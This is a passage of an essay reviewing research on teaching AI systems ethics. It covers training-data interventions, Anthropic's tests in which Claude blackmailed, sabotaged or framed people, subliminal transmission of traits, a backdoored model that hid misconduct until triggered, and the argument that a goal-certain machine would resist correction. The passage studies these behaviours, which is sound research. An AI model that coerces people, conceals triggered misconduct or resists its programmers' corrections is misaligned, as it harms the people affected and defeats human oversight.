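| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the AI in their good documents often considers the bad option and then rejects it, so a model that reads them learns about the temptation as well as the right response. The model whose training text was only filtered learned little about either. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the good documents still chose badly less often than the model trained on the usual text (9% of the time compared with 34%).

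The test was fairly easy, because a model only had to pick one of two given answers, and these models were too small to carry out a complicated deception. The good documents also lowered average scores on general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, and they didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment.

Teachers may be able to get most of this benefit late in training. When Tice and colleagues added the good documents only in about the last tenth of training, or even the last 1%, the base models improved at least as much as when the documents were included throughout. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the documents throughout chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in the last 1%, with about a tenth as many documents.

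This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' finding that late lessons barely changed a model's values, but the models may have had to learn different kinds of things. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* describe what AIs do, and the test questions are about what an AI would do in similar situations, so a model could do well by learning something close to a fact. Minder and colleagues' dilemmas required a model to apply a general outlook to situations that its lessons hadn't covered. Perhaps a model can learn facts about AIs late but needs longer to learn an outlook. Neither study compared the two kinds of lesson directly.

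The effects of late training can also fade. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a finished chatbot on about 3,000 documents that presented concern for animals as a normal part of good decisions. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, while a copy trained on questions and answers about animals scored 40%. But after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The documents also contained about 27 times as much text as the questions and answers, so the original advantage may have had little to do with the format.

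### Right answers and the reasons for them

Anthropic has tested how much difference reasons make. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in invented scenarios where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of trials on average. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but this reduced the rate only to 15%.

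Next they generated new answers with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and act openly, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant in these examples still resisted every temptation, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of what it was doing instead of only doing its task. The best version reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

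Including reasons in the training examples may help because they make wrong generalisations less likely. Suppose the assistant finds emails about an engineer's affair and doesn't use them. That fits "never coerce people", but it also fits "ignore personal emails" and "behave well when this might be a test". If the assistant explains that using them would mean exploiting the man's private life to force his decision, the first rule becomes much more likely than the others.

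In the most efficient lessons, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant, which faced no temptation itself, gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens that resembled the test, and the model trained on advice also did better on a broader check of its conduct. This is strong evidence of generalisation, because a model that learns to advise other people could easily fail to apply the advice to itself.

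The benefit of the training depended on the quality of the advice. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each dilemma from a section of Anthropic's constitution, improved the draft and wrote an answer. It then reread the whole conversation beside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to match it more closely. Misconduct was 2% when the researchers skipped improving the dilemmas, about the same as with the full process, but skipping the final rewrite of the answers raised it to 19% and removed most of the benefit.

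That result shows how much the quality of the answers matters, but not that the reasons made the difference, because the rewriting could also have changed the advice. The drop from 15% to 3% is better evidence for reasons, since the assistant resisted temptation in both sets of examples, though the answers may still have differed in tone and care. A cleaner experiment would keep every decision the same and change only whether the assistant explains it.

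Kutasov and colleagues also warn against lessons that look too much like the test. After training on such lessons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on them. Variety made training more effective even when it seemed irrelevant, as when ordinary harmful requests came with descriptions of software tools that the assistant never needed.

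A clean-slate learner might get less from the same lessons, because it would have no moral ideas for the explanations to draw on. If it knew enough about people, it could understand that a threat would force the engineer's decision, but it would still have to learn that this counts against making the threat.

### Can a teacher pass on more than it writes?

Models wrote most of the lessons in these experiments, and model raising would depend even more on model-written lessons. This creates a risk of subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits.

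Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than before. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports for Live Science that models can also pick up violent tendencies from training data that never mentions violence.

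Alex Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, explained it by the fact that teacher and student start out as copies of the same model. A simplified version of the argument needs only a little algebra. Suppose the two models start with the same internal numbers, and learning to love cats changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Let J be a table of how much each output on a given number list changes when each internal number changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its internal numbers change by

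step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the step by Δ shows whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher did:

Δ · step = η |JΔ|²

The right-hand side can't be negative, so whenever the outputs differ, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, even if the lesson has nothing to do with cats. If the two models had started with different numbers, they would have had different tables, and this result wouldn't be guaranteed.

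The effect is stronger when teacher and student share a starting point, but a shared starting point isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) taught small models to prefer an animal, then trained student models on number lists those teachers wrote. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students became more likely to name the animal than any student in a comparison group not trained on the biased teachers' lists. Among those students, the typical increase was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their pretraining text in a different order, 19% of students did so, with a typical increase of only 0.8 points.

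Other training methods can remove the advantage of sharing a model. Tang and colleagues also tried having the student write the text while the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences then passed between different models about as readily as between copies of the same one.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's internal numbers instead of training a small add-on, a common way to save computing power. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same instruction as its training, but in only 13% when there was no instruction. Tang and colleagues later found the effect in a small model even when they adjusted all its numbers, so the add-on isn't essential. A trait that appears only in some settings is still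 a concern, because it is easy to miss.

Number lists also give a teacher far fewer ways to pass something on than a corpus of moral stories would. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through ordinary text, even after filters had removed explicit references to them. This weakens Aydin and colleagues' assurance that a teacher is safe as long as nobody is trying to trick it, because a teacher could pass on a flaw while writing exactly what its makers asked for.

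It is also hard to choose a good teacher by its behavior. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similarly strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents were written. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, three models wrote documents about animals from identical templates. Students of one scored 47% on the compassion test, and students of the other two scored 37% and 38%. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 to write their lessons because the more powerful Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove. But they used some of those lessons to train Sonnet 4 itself or its base model, and hidden traits pass most easily between such closely related models.

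### Requirements for the lessons

No experiment has yet tested a complete set of lessons on a clean-slate learner, but the evidence supports five requirements.

1. The lessons need contrasting pairs. A household robot can own up to breaking a cup or hide the pieces, and its teachers can be watching or not, which makes four cases and 16 possible rules for labelling them. If the teachers label only the two cases they can watch, four rules still fit. Labelling the other two leaves one. Teachers can't supervise what happens in an empty house, but they can write a story about it and label what the robot does. They should also include pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the cup, and get the same verdict.

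2. They need breadth, which means many kinds of wrongdoing in many settings and forms of writing. Ten thousand stories about theft may teach a learner less about cruelty than a few hundred stories about cruelty would. Teachers should keep some kinds of conduct out of the lessons altogether, so that they can use them as tests before release.

3. Each verdict needs a reason that the learner can understand. A clean-slate learner can't make much of "it was a betrayal", but it may be able to follow "she had trusted him with the key, and he used it to rob her". It would need to know about trust, keys and robbery first, which is an argument for teaching it about people before teaching it ethics. The success of the 20% start suggests that a short delay needn't make a model less safe, though Minder and colleagues' results are a reason not to wait too long.

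4. The teachers need to know where every example came from. For each one they should record who or what wrote it, which instructions the writer had, and, if the writer was a model, how its makers trained it. Filters can't be relied on to catch a trait that the words don't mention. With good records, developers who discover a flaw in one writer can remove all its work and train again. Using unrelated models as writers, along with some people, would also make it less likely that every lesson carries the same flaw.

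5. The lessons should record disagreement among the teachers. Suppose six out of ten teachers say that Carla should speak to her neighbour about the stolen drill before doing anything else, and four say that she should go straight to the police. If the learner sees only the majority's verdict, the usual training procedure pushes its confidence in that verdict towards 100%, as if nobody had disagreed. If it sees all ten verdicts, and p is the probability it gives to the majority's answer, its average error score is −(0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)). This is lowest when p is 0.6, so the learner does best by reporting the real split. Recording which teachers disagreed would also help it to spot local customs, and would make mistaken labels easier to find. A single constitution, like the one behind Minder and colleagues' comments, can't supply this information.

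## How could a learner judge its own examples?

A record of disagreement among the teachers can reveal a mistaken label only if at least one of them disagreed with it. Suppose the teachers all grew up in a town that looks down on foreigners, and they all label it "permissible" to keep a ladder borrowed from a foreign lodger. A learner that started from a clean slate learned what "wrong" means entirely from these teachers. It seems to have no standard except their labels, so it is hard to see how it could recognize that one of them is mistaken.

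The learner can get some evidence about whether a label is correct by comparing it with all the others. How much this helps depends on the kind of mistake the teachers made.

### Careless mistakes and shared ones

Teachers sometimes misread a story or press the wrong key. If they make such mistakes independently, the cure is to ask more teachers. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and three of them vote. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

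0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The majority vote of three teachers is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With eleven teachers this rises to about 98.8%, and it approaches 100% as the number of teachers grows.

Now suppose that each teacher is still right 80% of the time, but that they all make the same mistake on a tenth of the cases, such as those about foreigners. On the other cases, each is independently right eight times out of nine. A majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time and a majority of eleven just under 90%, and adding more teachers cannot raise this above 90%.

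Agreement also becomes misleading. The eleven teachers are unanimous in about 35% of cases, including the 10% that they all get wrong, so about 29% of their unanimous verdicts are mistaken. When they disagree, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. A learner that checked only the disputed labels would miss almost all of the majority's mistakes.

Weighting the teachers by ability has the same limit. Item response models, which come from educational testing, use the pattern of answers to estimate how able each rater is and how hard each case is. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) ranked raters with and without the true labels, and the two rankings matched well on all but one dataset. Such a model would quickly identify a teacher who labels at random. But if only one teacher in the town thought it wrong to cheat foreigners, that teacher would keep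 disagreeing with everyone else, and the model would tend to rate that teacher as less able.

### Verdicts and principles correcting each other

Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", also described how people justify their rules of reasoning. They give up a rule if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and they give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics, and gave the name reflective equilibrium to the state in which verdicts and principles agree. As a procedure, it goes roughly like this:

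1. Collect verdicts on particular cases, leaving out any that people reached in anger or fear, or because they stood to gain.
2. Look for principles that would explain most of them.
3. Where a principle and a verdict conflict, change whichever has less support from everything else.
4. Repeat until the conflicts are gone, and consider rival principles along the way.

Suppose the town's teachers supplied five labels:

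- Keeping a drill that a neighbour lent you is wrong.
- Keeping a book that the library lent you is wrong.
- Keeping a ladder that a foreign lodger lent you is permissible.
- Breaking a promise to a foreign lodger is wrong.
- Reading a foreign lodger's letters is wrong.

The principle "give borrowed things back to their owners" explains the first two labels but conflicts with the third. The learner could keep the third label by adding "unless the owner is foreign", but no other case needs that exception, and the last two labels don't suggest that foreigners' claims count for less. It makes more sense to change the verdict on the ladder, even though every teacher agreed with it.

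Sometimes the principle should change instead. In Plato's example, a friend lends you a weapon, goes mad and asks for it back. If the teachers label keeping the weapon permissible, that label also conflicts with the principle. This time the exception "unless giving it back would get someone hurt" also explains why you may hold on to a drunk friend's car keys, so the learner should keep the label and add the exception to the principle. Guarini's contrast cases apply the same method to two verdicts at a time.

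What the procedure removes depends on the rest of the collection. If the teachers had added thirty labels permitting people to cheat, insult and spy on foreigners, the exception for foreigners would have had plenty of support. The verdict protecting a lodger's letters would then have been the odd one, and the same procedure would have removed it.

### Putting a number on coherence

To do this with thousands of labels, a machine needs a measure of how well they fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced one in a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). They wanted to train models on tasks that are too hard for people to label reliably, so ICM uses no human labels. A base model labels the examples itself, and the method searches for the set of labels, D, with the highest score:

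U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To calculate it, the method hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is close to zero if every label is easy to guess from the others and very negative if the labels are hard to guess. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight α normally starts at 50.

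Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. The probabilities below are invented to show how the scoring works. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the other three | Contradictions counted | Score |
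|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.95 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | 0 | −240.8 |

The first set wins, but the third set, its mirror image, also contains no contradictions. The third set loses only because the model already has a rough idea of what "harmless" means. A learner without that idea would have no reason to prefer the first set to the third.

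Twenty examples already have more than a million possible sets of labels, so ICM can't try them all. It searches step by step:

1. Choose a few examples, usually eight, label them at random and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent way of labelling the two examples and keep the one that scores best.
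5. Recalculate the total score. If it has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen by an amount d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
6. Go back to step 2.

The last rule lets the search try some unpromising changes early on, when it may need to escape a bad start, but fewer later. The direct repair in step 4 matters because the penalty for contradictions is fairly small. If the all-true labels had been slightly more predictable, at 0.99 each, that set would have scored −6.0 and won.

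Wen and colleagues fine-tuned models on ICM's labels. These models did about as well as models trained on correct labels at recognising common misconceptions and checking school mathematics. They scored 68.0% at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers, while models trained on crowd workers' labels scored 65.5%. In another experiment, the researchers started the search with labels that were all wrong. The final accuracy was only moderately lower, because later steps corrected the early mistakes. A model can therefore overturn bad labels if it already has the concept that they misapply.

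ICM fails if the model doesn't have the concept. The researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a model which of two poems was better, without telling it about the preference. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. ICM can find only salient concepts, meaning ones the model already tends to notice.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this by treating the search as a preference for simplicity. The most coherent set of labels is the one with the shortest description in the language supplied by the pretrained model. As with "grue", how short a description is depends on the language. A clean-slate learner could still run the search after learning something from its teachers, but its language would then come partly from the labels it was checking.

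### Moral verdicts without human labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested ICM on moral cases with four base models. On 2,024 judgements from the Norm Bank, which Delphi learned from, ICM's labels agreed with the crowd's at least 81% of the time for every model, more often than the chatbot versions of the same models did. On ETHICS, models trained on human labels did better than ICM's own labels, but on most tasks models fine-tuned on ICM's labels did as well as those trained on human labels. ICM also reduced the error rate on the human rights statements written for Delphi from about 12% for the base models to 4.1%.

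The results varied by subject. One model's accuracy on everyday morality rose from 67% to 96%, but on utilitarian items only from 49% to 60%. These items ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. In one pair, someone plays hide-and-seek with a little brother, who either giggles every time he is caught or gets tired enough to nap without whining. Alizadeh and colleagues think that models find it hard to weigh outcomes. Labels on other examples may also be less useful here. Knowing that theft is wrong helps a model judge fraud, but knowing that one game was fun hardly helps it judge the value of a nap.

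This result is good evidence that base models learn much of conventional morality in pretraining, as the probe experiments also suggested. Some of the agreement could come from memory, because both collections have been available for years and the models may have been trained on parts of them. The result isn't evidence that ICM can find a crowd's mistakes, because the test treats the crowd's labels as correct.

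A direct test would start with labels that careful people had checked. Researchers would flip some at random and others according to a pattern, such as every label that protects foreigners, then count how many of each kind the method restored. The arithmetic above suggests that the method would do much better with the random flips.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, show why coherence can't be the whole standard. They used ICM to infer how people in 13 countries, and US Democrats, Republicans and independents, would answer survey questions. They then put these labels in a model's prompt and tested the model on new questions. With ICM's labels, it predicted the national answers 71.7% of the time and the political ones 81.9%, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% with real survey answers. The same search can therefore produce coherent sets of values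 for both Democrats and Republicans.

Coherence still helped. When Mahbub and colleagues scrambled the labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate, the model did about eight percentage points worse on both surveys. They connect this with reflective equilibrium, and suggest that a set of values is valid because its parts are consistent with one another. Their own results are a reason to doubt this, since the sets of values they recovered are each fairly consistent but conflict with one another.

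### When another pattern is easier to find

A learner that looks for the most coherent pattern may find one that has nothing to do with ethics. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models political statements from a fact-checking website and asked which were true. With nearly every method, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. They didn't test ICM, but they tested a related method that takes less compute, and both depend on what is salient to the model. Given a set of moral labels, a learner might likewise settle on "what one political party disapproves of" or "what is unpleasant to read about", and then change all the labels that don't fit as if they were errors.

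The methods also gave contested political claims about as much confidence as school arithmetic, so a learner's confidence would be a poor guide to which of its corrections to trust. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. People use these methods when they have no reliable labels, so they have nothing to check the results against.

Some of ICM's success may come simply from its examples making the task clear to the model. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed models a few examples with random labels. This closed between 53% and 93% of the performance gap between giving a model no examples and giving it many correct ones. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples must have helped mostly by making the task clear. The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one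 attempt, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of training examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly another ten percentage points, while their label-free methods mostly gained nothing or got worse. They think that this much training teaches a model something new instead of bringing out what it already knows. A clean-slate learner has to learn something new from the start, so it would probably benefit much less from these methods than a pretrained model does.

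### Students that outdo their teachers

A learner can also keep its teachers' labels and still outperform them. In 2023 a team at OpenAI led by Collin Burns imitated people supervising machines cleverer than themselves by training GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, roughly as capable as GPT-2. The student made fewer mistakes than its teacher. It came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where the labels disagreed. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalisation. It probably happened because the weak model's mistakes were hard to predict, while the strong model had already learned much of what the task required. The team warned that human mistakes might be easier for a strong model to learn.

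Later results are mixed. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time. The model was right about 80% of the time when given either correct labels or labels from ICM, but it did much worse when its prompt contained people's labels, only 53.8% of which were right. Wen and colleagues describe ICM as an extreme form of weak-to-strong generalisation in which the student ignores the teacher.

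Canavan and colleagues tried a compromise, in which a model learns from reliable labels on easy cases and then judges hard ones. With a large model, this was the only method that did well at recognising malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the available examples were safe. Like most of the other methods, it failed on the political statements. For ethics, this would mean labelling clear cases very carefully and letting the learner apply what it learned to disputed ones. That seems sensible, but if a prejudice affects the labels on the clear cases too, the learner will carry it over to the disputed ones.

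In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) fine-tuned a small model on the kind of insecure code that had turned other models malicious. After each response, the model evaluated whether its motive, reasoning and result were ethical. If it decided they weren't, the method generated an ethical alternative, and training pushed the model towards that and away from the original. This ethical training had a tenth of the weight of the coding training.

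A larger model gave the model trained with the check an average alignment score of 91, compared with 85 for one trained without it and 90 for the best rival method. The wording of the question made little difference, and "what would Jesus do?" worked about as well as Asimov's laws. The check used a frozen copy of the model, so it judged new examples by the standards the model already had. A learner starting from a clean slate could do the same once it had some standards, so the quality of its first examples is especially important. In another model, which had learned to hide misconduct until it met a trigger, the check detected the misconduct only after the trigger had appeared.

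### Evidence or definition

All these methods let a learner overrule a label, but it isn't obvious what justifies this. If "wrong" means "whatever the teachers label wrong", then no label can be mistaken, and a learner that rejects one is just disobeying the teachers.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, proposed that a machine should treat its programmers' statements as evidence about a target that they may misdescribe. He called the target Friendliness. The machine would have its own beliefs about how likely the programmers are to approve of friendly actions and object to unfriendly ones. He gives an example with 100,000 possible worlds:

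| | Programmers approve | Programmers object | Programmers are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is friendly (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| The action is unfriendly (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

Before hearing from the programmers, the machine gives the action a 90% chance of being friendly. If they approve, this rises to 99.86%. If they object, the chance that it is unfriendly rises to 99.90%. If they say nothing, the chance that it is friendly rises to 95.24%, because these programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions than good ones. The machine nearly always accepts what they say, but it leaves a small chance that they are mistaken.

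That chance matters when one statement conflicts with thousands of others. Yudkowsky imagines a traffic machine whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, to get each car to its destination at 40 miles per hour. If they then give 39 for vehicle 4,145, the machine may flag the number as a possible mistake, but only if it assumes that its target is regular. A machine that treated every instruction as a separate fact would have no basis for flagging it, just as Mitchell's unbiased learner has no basis for classifying the last case.

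Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to learn what causes people's verdicts, so that it could discount those with bad causes. He wrote, "We use the whole of our existing morality to make judgements about the parts." Suppose someone proposes that requests from people whose surnames begin with P should count half as much as other people's. We reject this because nothing about these people seems to justify the difference. If the proposer answers that people with these surnames give 90% of all mime performances, part of the argument is now a factual claim that the machine can check. The teachers who think it permissible to keep a lodger's ladder may likewise believe that foreigners never return what they borrow. A learner that found this belief false would have a reason to distrust the label, even if all the other labels agreed with it.

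Treating the labels as the definition of good also makes a machine harder to correct. Suppose a machine is certain of three goals and its programmers want to remove one. It predicts that it will achieve all three if it refuses and only two if it agrees, so its current goals favor refusing. If the machine instead treats its goals as best guesses about a target, the programmers' correction gives it new information about that target, and so a reason to accept it. Defining good as whatever satisfies the programmers would bring back the danger Hibbard conceded, that the machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy.

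The obvious difficulty with the evidence view is that a young machine would get the numbers in the table from its programmers, who would in effect be vouching for themselves. Yudkowsky accepts that this is circular and that it limits how far the machine can trust the programmers. If it assigns a 0.2% chance to their being badly biased, no assurance from them can raise its trust above 99.8%, because biased programmers would give the same assurance. Honest mistakes would lower its trust a little, but a deliberate lie could do far more damage, because the programmers who lied would also have supplied its methods for detecting lies.

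A learner can't tell from the labels alone that its teachers are right more often than they are wrong. If it assumed they were usually wrong, it could flip every label and get equally coherent verdicts, like the mirror image in the ICM example. So it needs a built-in assumption that its teachers are mostly right, which is an inductive bias with no ethical content.

The learner also needs to know what its teachers are mostly right about. If the target is again the verdict they would reach after careful thought, the learner has some authority to question a hurried or prejudiced label, because it is appealing to the teachers' own better judgement. But if the townspeople would still approve of cheating foreigners after careful thought, their labels aren't mistakes by this standard.

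### Building in a standard

*Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) proposes a standard that doesn't depend on the teachers in this way. Designers would build in a few very general principles, such as the worth of a human being, to constrain everything the machine learns later. The machine would accept a learned norm as moral knowledge only if it could justify the norm from these principles. It could still learn conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, from the people around it.

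A machine with guard rails could keep a bad example without adopting the belief it expresses. If someone on Twitter tells it to hate a group of people, it can record this as evidence of what some people believe. It would need to treat labels as evidence and weigh each example against the others, because if labels defined what is good, it would have to accept this one. *Teaching Claude Why* uses a similar idea in its rewriting step, where a model corrected its answers against a written constitution.

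Olson also proposes a test for whether a machine's good verdicts depend on good teachers. Researchers would first train it on ordinary examples, then on a second set with the verdicts reversed and some strange exceptions added, such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop". A machine that understands morality should change its verdicts about clothes and manners but not about harm. The test is clever because a machine can't pass it by accepting every label or by ignoring the whole second set. But the researchers have to decide in advance which norms are moral and which are conventional, and people disagree about this.

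A learner with built-in moral principles doesn't start from a clean slate, and those principles are only as good as the people who choose them. Olson raises this objection and compares it to an old objection to basing morality on God's commands, with the programmers in God's place. The reply is that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook. That helps, but the more abstract a principle is, the more the learner has to work out for itself. "Don't harm people" doesn't settle whether keeping the ladder harms the lodger, and Olson agrees that learning what counts as harm would take a lot of experience. If a built-in principle were wrong, no number of good examples would correct it.

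### Throwing out the good examples

A learner that can reject bad examples can also reject good ones. Suppose its other lessons have made it 99% sure that keeping the lodger's ladder is wrong, and it assumes that each teacher is right 95% of the time. One teacher then labels keeping it "permissible". The odds that it is wrong fall from 99 to 1 to

99 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 5.2

or about 84%, so the learner rightly rejects the label. If a second teacher independently gives the same label, the figure drops to about 21% and the learner should give in. If both teachers got their view from the same town, though, the second label adds very little.

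A learner whose lessons covered only ordinary loans might be 99% sure that borrowed things should go back to the lender. Suppose a careful teacher then gives it the story of Carla and the stolen drill, labelled "wrong to return it to the neighbour". The same calculation leads the learner to reject this label, which was the most useful one it could have received. An unusual verdict may be a mistake or the first sign that the learner has the wrong rule, and the learner can't tell which from the probabilities alone.

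Reasons can help the learner tell these apart. The reason "The neighbour never had a good claim to the drill" also explains why it is wrong to buy stolen goods, so the label on Carla's story has support that an exception for foreigners given without a reason lacks. Teachers can give bad reasons too, but the learner can check those against its other examples.

It is also safer for a learner to ask about a suspicious label than to change it. In one of Yudkowsky's imaginary conversations, a machine has concluded that it should turn the universe into copies of its programmer, but it spends ten seconds checking first, because asking would do far less harm than being wrong. A few well-chosen questions can make a large difference. Mahbub and colleagues identified the questions about Nigeria on which their model was least certain and gave it the real survey answers to four of them. Its accuracy rose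 by more than thirty percentage points, to 70%, whereas four answers to randomly chosen questions raised it only to 42%.

Asking works best when a learner's labels conflict, because the learner can then tell which ones to ask about. If it had thirty labels against foreigners and one in their favour, it would ask about the favourable one, and the townspeople would tell it that the label was a mistake. It would probably need teachers from outside the town to learn that the other thirty were wrong.

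## Will a learner that can tell right from wrong act on it?

Even if teachers from another town correct the learner, and it comes to judge that keeping the foreign lodger's ladder is wrong, it may still keep the ladder. Labelled stories train a machine to give correct verdicts, but a robot that has to clean a gutter by noon must act without being asked for one. Whether good verdicts lead to good conduct is a separate question, which philosophers debated long before anyone tried to train a machine.

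### Judging an act wrong without caring

Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it. Externalists think the judgement motivates only people who have some further desire, such as a desire to do what is right. Their favourite example is the amoralist, who agrees that selling a borrowed drill is wrong and can explain why, but has no motivation not to do it. David Brink argued in the 1980s that we can conceive of such a person, so internalism must be false.

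An internalist can answer, following R. M. Hare, that the amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean "what people call wrong". On this view, a machine that sorts acts perfectly but isn't motivated by the result has learned only what its teachers call wrong. Labels alone can hardly distinguish that concept from "what is wrong", so a machine could learn the first without the second.

Michael Smith defended internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Suppose a voter plans to support one party, and a friend persuades her that it would be right to support the other. If she is a good person, her motivation changes along with her judgement. Externalists have to explain this by saying that she has a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith calls this desire a fetish, because good people care directly about things like honesty and their friends' welfare. Externalists reply that a person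 can care both about those things and about doing right.

Engineers might want a machine to care about individual people as well as about doing what is right. If it cared only about doing what is right, one mistake in its concept of right could ruin its conduct. If it also cared about a foreign lodger, it might hesitate to cheat him even after being taught that cheating foreigners is fine.

Smith's internalism holds that moral judgements motivate people in so far as those people are rational, so depression can break the connection between judgement and motivation. This doesn't guarantee that a machine will act on its moral judgements, since nobody has shown that a trained network is rational in the required sense. Unconditional internalism wouldn't help engineers either. It implies that a machine that keeps the lodger's ladder without any reluctance never sincerely judged this to be wrong,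 but it doesn't stop the machine from keeping the ladder.

### Psychopaths and their examiners

Psychopaths are the obvious real-life candidates for amoralists. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals the tests that separate moral rules from conventional ones. The psychopaths said that breaches of convention would be wrong even if the rules allowed them. Blair had expected the opposite mistake, that they would treat hurting someone as only a breach of convention. The psychopaths were also less likely than the other patients to mention the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong.

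Blair suggested that the patients in this study may have condemned everything because they wanted to seem reformed. If so, the study isn't evidence that psychopaths don't understand morality, though many people have taken it that way.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed that temptation in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 prisoners, who had varying degrees of psychopathy, that half of the acts on a list were morally wrong and asked which ones, so the prisoners couldn't just condemn everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he picked out the wrong acts, though intelligence and some components of the score did. The researchers concluded there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

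This fits externalism slightly better, but Hare's answer still works, because a prisoner could sort the list by remembering what other people condemn. Either way, some people who do terrible things can pass a written test on right and wrong, so anyone supervising a machine can't rely on such a test alone to predict how it will act.

### Would a loving family be enough?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to expect the same gap in machines. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), his series of essays about possible machines that learn as brains do, divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which Byrnes puts at about 96% of the brain's volume, starts with no useful knowledge and learns how the world works and which plans bring rewards. The much smaller steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, determines what is rewarding, including food, warmth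 and, Byrnes argues, social rewards such as being liked by people we admire.

Suppose engineers copied only the learning system, set it to find money rewarding, and had a loving family raise it. The machine would learn what comforts its parents and what upsets them, perhaps better than any child. But it would use this knowledge only when that helped it get money. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that normal intelligence can exist without normal social drives. For the upbringing to work, engineers would first have to build in those drives, and nobody yet knows in detail how the brain produces them. Similarly, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulated child could acquire its caregiver's values only because it started with an attachment to the caregiver.

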